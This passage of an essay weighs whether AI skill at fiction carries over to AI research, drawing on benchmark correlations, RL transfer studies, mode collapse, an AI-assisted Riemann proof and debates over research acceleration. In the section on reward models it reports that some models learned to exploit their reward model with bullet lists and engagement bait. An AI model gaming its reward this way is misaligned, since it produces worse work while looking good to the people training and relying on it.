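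Krakauer's explanation is that in the first period every company built its models in much the same way, with larger networks and more data. Later, companies began to train some models specially for code or for long chains of reasoning, and the models' strengths diverged. This explanation is plausible and fits the contingent world. But each period contains only seven models, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change.

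Epoch's median correlation of 0.68 between categories is a better guide to how abilities usually relate than the 0.04 Krakauer reports between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro. If programming and knowledge really were unrelated, it would be hard to believe that either had much to do with fiction. But Krakauer accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and a correlation from so few models can easily be far from the true one.

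Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the general component is removed, and interprets this as a trade-off in which a gain in one skill comes at the expense of another. Most of that result follows from the arithmetic of subtracting an average. In the invented table, subtracting A's average of 50 from its scores leaves −10, 0 and +10. These differences must add up to zero, so a model that scores above its average on one test must score below it on others. With five tests of equal weight, the remaining correlations will average about −0.25 even if no skill harms another, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern among the correlations is more informative. Hard mathematics still went with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks, which suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

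### Why factor studies disagree

Some researchers have found one factor, and others have found two or three. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks, including understanding long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting. Maimon and colleagues wanted enough factors to account for 85% of the variance, which can require several even if the first is very large. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

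The ADeLe Team, who developed a different way of measuring AI abilities, give two further reasons. First, the models keep changing. A factor can only reflect differences among the models in a study, so an ability that they all have, or all lack, will not show up. Comprehension might have appeared as a factor when most models could barely follow an argument, then disappeared once they all could. Second, most studies use a narrow range of tests. Epoch's analysis, for example, relied mostly on tests of reasoning and mathematics.

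Their own method starts with a list of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. They rate how much of each ability a task demands, then use a model's successes and failures to work out how much of each ability the model has. The resulting profiles can predict results on new kinds of task. Given one question that GPT-4o would answer correctly and one that it would get wrong, the method correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) also reports that many benchmarks test abilities they were not designed to test.

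The ADeLe Team think it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and also that their performance is jagged. That seems too strong, because in the invented table one component accounts for 80% of the variance, yet three models have quite different strengths. But they are right that a single score cannot predict where a particular model will fail. A profile could be more useful, because it might show whether planning a plot and planning an experiment require similar amounts of the same abilities.

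If no current model can run a research programme alone, all models get the same score on that task, so it can't correlate with any other. The same is true of writing a good novel alone, if no model can do that yet. The studies can only measure easier tasks on which models differ, and those are too short to require much planning or revision.

A correlation also cannot show that one ability requires the other. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Companies train nearly all of today's leading models on both stories and code, so the two abilities could rise together even if a model could easily have one without the other. To test whether one depends on the other, researchers have to change a model's training in one field and measure how its ability in the other changes.

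## Whether training in one field improves another

Experiments of this kind, most of them from 2025 and 2026, show that training on mathematics usually improves other technical work and, to a lesser extent, answers to everyday requests. It seems to do little for stories. Training on everyday requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Most of the models were small, and none of the experiments trained a model to write novels and then tested it on AI research.

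### What each stage of training rewards

Each time a model predicts a word during pretraining, it receives a penalty called the loss. If the model gave the actual next word a probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is about 1.39 when p is 25% and 0.69 when p is 50%. Pretraining gives a model such broad ability because, to lower its average loss, the model has to get better at predicting whatever the texts contain. Predicting the last line of a proof takes some mathematics, and predicting whom the detective in a mystery will accuse takes some understanding of the plot.

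Pretraining has an automatic score for fiction, but it measures how well the model predicts existing text, and a dull novel counts as much per word as a great one. Reinforcement learning can train a model for quality directly, as long as someone can supply a score for it.

### One training step on a problem and on a story

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a competition problem whose answer is 204. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer is 204 and 0 if it isn't. If two solutions are right, the average score is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the right solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It then adjusts the model so that the words of the right solutions become more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing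 from the problem.

Now suppose the request is for a story about a lighthouse keeper. There is no correct answer to compare the eight stories with, so developers score them with a reward model, a second model trained on many pairs of texts to predict which one people prefer. The scores might range from 6.1 to 6.9. The rest of the step is the same, but nobody can be sure that the story scored 6.9 is better than the one scored 6.1, because the reward model may give higher scores to longer stories or tidy endings.

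*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model built specifically for stories. It agreed with human judgements of creativity 68% of the time, where guessing between two stories would give 50%. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each example in a set of answers to open-ended requests. They found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed.

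More training does not remove a consistent error in the reward model. If the reward model slightly overrates sad endings, more training will produce more sad endings. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that some of their models learned to exploit a reward model by using bullet lists, and others by using engagement bait.

Training against an imperfect score can still improve a model's writing. In *Writing-RL* (2025), reinforcement learning on writing tasks raised a small model's score on a creative-writing benchmark from 49 to 73. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a larger model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on writing, with an AI judge comparing pairs of texts. The paper reports that it performed about as well as models that had first learned from examples.

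### From mathematics to other technical work

How a model learns mathematics affects what else it gets better at. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by imitation, predicting solutions that a stronger model had written. On a competition exam, the original model scored 13%, the reinforcement-learning copy 56% and the imitation copy 52%.

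Outside mathematics, the reinforcement-learning copy did much better than the imitating copy. Its programming score rose from 30% to 41%, while the imitating copy's fell to 22%. On a test of following precise instructions, the reinforcement-learning copy stayed at about 70%, while the imitating copy dropped from 69% to 42%. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the model less. It mostly shifted the probabilities of logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also shifted the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

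Results from other experiments conflict on which technical fields help one another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics raised puzzle scores from 9% to between 21% and 24% but made coding worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training in any of four fields improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle performance improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a model only on puzzles raised the share of hard mathematics problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts from 16% to 36%. Training in other fields improves mathematics fairly consistently, but its effects on coding and puzzles vary with the model and the tests.

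The experiment closest to the work of an AI researcher involved a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks raised the model's scores on six outside benchmarks by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. On a benchmark of software projects that take several hours, the model finished 5 of 20 projects after training, up from 1. The training therefore taught the model something about completing long jobs, but all six benchmarks tested coding, so the results do not show whether it could also finish a long story.

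### From everyday requests to mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training requests and the type of reward separately. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 requests each, using the same method. An AI judge marked the open-ended answers.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
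| Mathematics, scored by an answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half everyday requests, scored by a reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Everyday requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The copy trained on everyday requests improved nearly as much in mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics, even though it was never given a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The mathematics copy improved less than half as much as the other copy on open-ended requests. The same pattern appeared in a model twice the size and with a different AI judge.

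Practice at open-ended work improved the checkable work, and just 1,000 everyday requests were enough to raise the programming score to 83.5%. A model can hardly learn to program from so few conversations, so it must have acquired most of the skill in pretraining, and the later training made it use that skill more reliably. The experiment may therefore show less about one ability producing another than about two abilities the model already had, which would make it weaker evidence than it first seems that a good writer would also be a good researcher.

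Specialised practice also mattered more on harder problems. On a difficult competition exam, the copy trained on mathematics scored 14.3% and the copy trained on everyday requests scored 11.7%. Automated AI research is probably more like the difficult exam than the easy problems.

### What mathematics does for stories

The most direct evidence on stories comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used an AI judge to compare stories by these versions with stories by the original pretrained model. Versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or other scored tasks won about half of the comparisons, so this training had made their stories neither better nor worse. Versions that had also learned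 from example answers and from preferences won more than 97%.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared models on a creative-writing test. Models trained on mathematics scored between 40 and 68, while their own models, trained on everyday requests with a reward model, scored between 66 and 84. The gap may not be due to specialising in mathematics, because their models had first imitated answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in one case that step alone raised the score to 75. When they skipped it, their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0, and a version that another team had trained on mathematics scored 53.2. Before either kind of training, the model scored no more than about 39. Training on mathematics may therefore help a model that can barely write an answer, but do little for one that already writes competently.

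Rewarding a model only for the checkable part of a writing task can make its writing worse. In *RLMR* (2025), a model's writing quality fell from 6.14 to 5.73 when its reward depended only on meeting the stated requirements. When the reward depended only on writing quality, that score rose to 6.35, but the model became worse at following instructions. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that long reasoning before an answer improves writing much less than it improves mathematics.

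A few researchers have tried training models on creative tasks first. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewarded several models for making associations between ideas. Storytelling improved most and coding least, and one model became worse at coding. *Playing with Words* (2026) trained models on word-association puzzles, which have correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but in two smaller models, the variety of words used on one test fell by up to half.

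### Why models keep telling the same story

That loss of variety is called mode collapse, and preference training can cause it even when the raters are sensible. Suppose a model is equally likely to end a love story with a wedding or a parting, and 60% of raters prefer the wedding. A standard reward model will score the wedding higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training tries to maximise the score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, every story would end with a wedding. With it, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each ending by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the odds of a wedding become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of stories end with a wedding even though only 60% of raters prefer one.

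Real training rarely reaches this ideal solution, but it moves in that direction. The essayist Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the problem persists because each answer looks better on its own, and people notice the sameness only when they see many answers together. Gwern also says it is hard to get some models to write poems that don't rhyme. Someone searching for a good poem gains little by asking for more attempts if they are nearly identical.

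Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by asking each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to rate the similarity of the answers, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced identical sentences when asked for a social-media motto about success and wealth.

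Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, their similarity score was above 0.8 in 20–32% of cases. The original study's answers scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, so it is hard to say how unusual the models are. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

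Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers were already very similar after they had learned to follow instructions and before any preference training, so preference training isn't the only cause of the similarity. They then taught a pretrained model the form of a metaphor, using examples that had nothing to do with time or rivers, and it still came to favor river metaphors. When they added one example calling time a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers 48% of the time. They had to repeat the sandwich example five to seven times before it had much effect. Later training apparently strengthens habits from pretraining more easily than it adds new ones.

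Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety a model's stories lose during training. Sixteen stories by the original Olmo 3 model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different kinds of story. After full training, the number was about 2.6. The versions trained only on scored tasks kept nearly all their variety, but their stories were no better than the original model's. Most people would choose the fully trained model for a single short story, but the choice might be harder for someone who wanted ten novels, since those could be too similar to each other.

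### Remedies, and whether taste can be learned

The simplest remedy is to change the request, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably increased variety. Jiang and colleagues had less success making the choice of words more random, since 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. Developers can also change the training. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) lists methods that favour unusual answers among the good ones, or that treat two equally popular answers as a tie. *RISE-RL* (2026) reports a method that improved a small model's stories while increasing their variety by 5.8%, a small gain compared with the losses in Olmo 3.

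Variety also helps with mathematics. In the training step above, a model that writes the same solution eight times learns nothing, because all eight get the same score. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trained a model to give more varied answers and then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics. The model scored 45.9% and 47.8% on two sets of problems, compared with 40.9% and 43.8% for a standard version with the same mathematics training. This is one of the clearer cases in which a quality that writers need also made a model better at technical work.

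Varied ideas are of little use without the taste to choose among them. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), Gwern suggests that taste in mathematics might consist of a fairly small number of settings, learned by trial and error on two levels. A mathematician works on problems that seem promising, and over a career adjusts what seems promising based on how the work turned out. If that is right, a developer could find good settings and use them to guide a model's search through ideas, in fiction as well as in mathematics. Gwern already gets usable pieces by having a model brainstorm, rank and select, although a person still picks the good ones.

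The proposal is appealing because it suggests a machine could learn taste without anyone having to explain it. But the slower level of learning still requires feedback on how the work turned out. A mathematician can find out that an approach led to a proof, while a novelist has only readers' reactions.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows how far AI can get in a field where a computer can check the work. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis.

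*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and described them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checking program also found no errors.

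Alpöge contributed a great deal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who credits Alpöge with making "all the right (life) choices at the right time". Alpöge himself said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It seems that Alpöge mattered most in choosing the approach and Claude in completing it.

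Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that general intelligence has not arrived. He is right that the AI did not work autonomously. But its need for guidance on one of the hardest problems in mathematics is little evidence that it needs guidance on easier ones. The Quanta report contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

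Automatic checking made a proof of this kind possible. Written out for people, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any referee to read. On the day Alpöge announced it, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft.

Automatic checking also helps while a system is still working, because a model that learns at once that a step is wrong can fix it before going on. Spotting a bad chapter early saves work on a novel too, but novelists have no automatic checker. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that a model can reason well over a long project, but weaker evidence that it could notice its own mistakes without help.

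People also cannot learn from Lean which steps are worth trying or why the finished proof works. Rubinstein has been using three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The second draft was 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

### Where AI research falls

Reinforcement learning suits some parts of AI research better than others, because only some of the work can be checked. A model can propose a change, train small networks with and without it, and compare their losses. Reinforcement learning can reward that work much as it rewards a correct answer, although each score may take hours of computing, while checking an answer takes an instant. A test score can also mislead, because a model may learn to do well on one test without becoming more useful.

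There is no such score for choosing research questions. A failed experiment may have been a good idea, and the value of a new method may become clear only years later. Developers could train a reward model on which papers other researchers cited, but citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, as sales are of a novel's. Reinforcement learning should therefore improve AI's ability to run experiments sooner than its ability to choose questions. This fits with OpenAI, where people still set the research priorities.

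If judging questions and judging stories both depend on learned reward models, better reward models could improve both. The Olmo 3 results suggest that training on more mathematics and code alone will not improve both.

### Building a writer without being one

An AI that could do research might produce another AI that writes well without writing well itself. In an online discussion about how AI will develop, one person asked whether an AI researcher would need superhuman writing ability to improve the writing of later models. Another replied that human researchers do not need it, since people have built vision systems that outperform them at some tasks without improving their own eyesight. The second person admitted that writing is messier because its quality is subjective, but thought the vast amount of text on the internet would probably be enough to train a superhuman writer, even if its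 makers did not understand creative writing well.

The same person gave another reason to expect the abilities to arrive together. An AI that was better than people at AI research would probably match them at most basic mental tasks, including learning from few examples, so it could pick up other skills quickly. By this argument, good novels would follow automated AI research, because the AI could either learn to write them or build another system that could.

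The first person was less sure and listed the kinds of work that go into a better model, such as designing algorithms, engineering, collecting data and testing safety. Both were willing to leave data out of the discussion, but data is the hardest part for fiction. The makers of a vision system can tell when it improves because people can label a photograph of a cat correctly, while the makers of a system that writes fiction need to know which of two novels is better, which is harder to judge.

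Researchers can get part of the way to training an AI to write well by having it imitate existing books. Those who fine-tuned GPT-4o on famous authors' books did not need to write like Han Kang themselves, because they could use her books as the standard. Imitation helps less when the goal is a novel unlike any that already exists.

Asking readers would be slow. If an automated researcher wanted 25 people to compare each of 1,000 pairs of novels, and each novel took eight hours to read, the comparisons would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people reading full-time for a year. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the software scored about 61,000 answers in around three hours. So an automated researcher would have to rely mostly on a reward model and use human readers sparingly, to find where the reward model was wrong.

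How well this works depends on how predictable readers are. If Gwern is right that taste comes down to a few settings, a modest number of readers might be enough, and good AI novels could appear soon after automated AI research. If taste is more complicated, AI systems could spend years producing better AI mathematicians and programmers before they produced a much better AI novelist.

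## The view that general intelligence yields little in practice

Some sceptics would reject the argument that creative ability carries over to research, whatever the training experiments showed. They make one of two claims, which they often conflate. The first claim is that there is no general ability, only many separate skills. If so, an AI that learned to plan and judge novels would have learned nothing it could use elsewhere, which contradicts the argument's second premise. The second claim is that general ability exists but achieves little without knowledge, tools, experiments and institutions. This contradicts the third premise, that AI research needs a novelist's skills and little else.

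If the first claim is right, a good AI novelist may be very bad at research, whereas if the second is right, it may be an excellent researcher that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. In that case, automated AI research could arrive as early as anyone expects, because its definition requires only that AI do the work. But it could make less difference than people hope or fear.

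### Whether intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but humans are highly specialised. They deal well with the physical world and with one another, but play chess badly compared with machines. He said they think of themselves as general only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them.

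Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather, and went on to invent chess and build airliners.

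LeCun answered by calculating that brains can perform only a vanishingly small share of possible visual tasks. He treated the signal from an eye as a million bits, and a visual task as a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible signal. There are 2^1,000,000 signals, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. A brain has about 10^14 connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible brains, far fewer than the number of rules.

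The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the missing rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want a machine to produce. The argument about novels only requires an ability that covers fiction and AI research, and ordinary human brains can do both. LeCun himself said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

His claim would be more damaging if it were about tasks people care about. Current models can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, which gives his claim some support, but the strong general factor in their test scores counts against it. Neither fact shows whether a model could create worthwhile art without being able to do AI research, or the reverse.

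### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, made both claims in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, each AI would design a better one, at an ever faster pace. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, in which he denies that general intelligence exists and says that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He thinks most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people.

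Chollet argued that if a better brain were enough, the people with the highest IQs should dominate science. He doubted that many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or higher would solve an important problem. The physicist Richard Feynman, by contrast, reportedly scored 126. Mind Matters (2018) also quotes Chollet as saying that no single person among the billions who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own.

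MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, soon published a long response to the essay, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The difference between species is the hardest for Chollet to explain. A chimpanzee that grows up in a house full of books never learns to read them, so the brain matters as well as the surroundings. Differences in IQ among people are tiny compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and are weak evidence of what a much more capable machine could do.

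The point about billions of brains is weaker. No brain has designed an airliner unaided either, but large groups of people have. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model, and each copy has learned much of what people have written through pretraining. The copies lack knowledge that people never wrote down, such as the sense a laboratory's researchers have for which results to distrust.

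Chollet has a better argument about science. In an interview published as *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem solving, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He argues that important discoveries have come at a roughly steady rate even though the number of researchers has grown rapidly and their tools have improved. This is a good reason to doubt that progress must explode. But if steady progress needs steadily growing effort, a sudden jump in effort, such as the arrival of AI researchers, should still speed it up for a while.

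### Hanson on many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that intelligence is one thing an AI could improve. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined people hoping for a theory of "betterness" that would let them improve everything at once. Nobody expects such a theory, because making a better shoe and making a better law require different knowledge. He thinks "intelligence" is a similar summary word. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he treated intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. A system raises its average by acquiring many particular skills and facts, most of which help only a little, so he expects no single project to quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

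The history of pretraining is the best answer to him. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that although modern AI looks like a collection of techniques for particular abilities, most of those techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, pretraining. Developers improved one predictor, and it got better at translation, poetry and debugging without a separate program for each.

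Still, Hanson can point to the many ways people improved that predictor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's methods with each year's datasets from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by a factor of about 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. Cleaning and selecting data is the sort of patient, detailed work Hanson has in mind. The experiment used small training runs and fairly easy tests, so the balance may differ for the largest models.

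METR (2026) describes another example, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Entrants set records by changing the network's design, low-level code or training procedure, and each record builds on earlier ones. By April 2026, four recent records had been credited to AI agents.

Hanson's account of progress may be right and still give little reason to expect humans to keep doing AI research. Agents are well suited to work that consists of thousands of small improvements, because a company can run many of them at once and test each change. Hanson's account also fits Jack Clark's view that most AI research needs little originality, which weakens the link between being able to write good novels and being able to do AI research.

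### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and jobs around them.

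Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than people thousands of years ago, with almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be very powerful. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting world politics or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, an AI is unlikely to be able to steer its viewers through customised films, as the online reader feared.

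The case for this view is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own products without waiting for a customer or a regulator. OpenAI's researchers, for example, were relying on agents for daily troubleshooting within months. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster model improvement from its wider effects, which depend on adoption.

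Even inside the AI companies, AI performs much worse in daily use than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmark scores would predict. The prediction was 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. So Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a test score is a poor guide to usefulness also holds inside the companies.

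### Amdahl's law

Most talk of bottlenecks draws on an argument that the computer designer Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

A ten-week research project might consist of eight weeks of reading, planning, coding and analysis, and two weeks of waiting for models to train. If AI does the first eight weeks of work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so extra intelligence applied to that work can make the project at most five times faster.

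The law assumes that the remaining 20% stays fixed. A better researcher might get the same answer from a training run half as long, which would cut the project to one week and make it ten times faster. The main dispute is therefore whether intelligence can shorten the waiting as well as the thinking.

A large increase in coding output can produce a much smaller increase in productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive, though the gain may be far less than eightfold.

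### How far thinking can replace computing power

Economists use a more flexible formula, in which a company can use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at the start, research output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ). The further ρ falls below zero, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. The table shows output when computing power stays at 1.

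| Value of ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the last three rows show similar speed-ups, although one has a ceiling below six and another has no ceiling. A company could therefore get a large speed-up from AI now and still be unable to tell whether it would soon reach a limit.

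Past data haven't settled the value of ρ, which reflects how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour could easily replace computing power. In another, where experiments had to grow along with the largest models, it hardly could.

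In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the possible effects of advanced AI, published an analysis of the problem by Tom Davidson. He thought the tighter limits in economic studies were a poor guide to AI research, partly because those studies cover industries where people have less freedom to rearrange the work. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and test ideas on smaller models. More efficient training methods would also let them run more experiments on the same chips.

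The training contest provides some evidence that small experiments can be enough. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training, worked well there, and developers later used it in very large models such as Kimi K2. But Forethought has also considered the possibility that many good methods work only at a large scale, or have benefits that can be detected only at that scale. If so, small experiments would miss them, and progress would depend on how fast companies could build bigger computers.

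Developers may also be able to get around a bottleneck. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared openly released models whose pretraining was equally good. Newer ones still improved, mainly through later training, at about half the rate of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If pretraining stalled, progress might therefore continue at roughly half the pace. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models.

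### What has happened at Anthropic

The best test of these ideas so far is METR's investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

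METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI currently accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If each had supplied half of earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5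 times as fast.

Cotra considers a speed-up of two to three times and uses the formula in the last row of the table. Labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people would supply without AI. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the last row is right. If ρ were −0.4, a threefold speed-up would take about 22 times the labour, and informal estimates are too rough to distinguish 12 from 22.

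Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that sceptics who expected extra labour to achieve almost nothing without extra computing power look wrong, but thinks computing power could still become a limit later. At ρ = −1, even unlimited labour could not make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. Getting twice the progress from roughly ten times the labour is also a poor return, and is close to what someone who believed in bottlenecks would have predicted.

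Davidson also asks whether better AI could do more research and so produce still better AI. Suppose each improvement leads to another 0.7 times as large. The improvements then shrink, adding up to 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 times the first one. If each leads to another 1.1 times as large, they keep growing. Davidson finds the evidence for the second case stronger than before but not overwhelming. Even in the first case, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

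*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This would be the most important finding for this dispute if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

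The speed-up may also have a different explanation. In a late 2026 comment on a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI labour for that change, because agents were too weak then. Anthropic's models show one similar doubling, about a year later, and the writer asks why it isn't the result of the same advance in training, adopted later. METR may have an answer based on evidence that isn't public, but until that is published, the 80% figure is an informed guess by people with good access.

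### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

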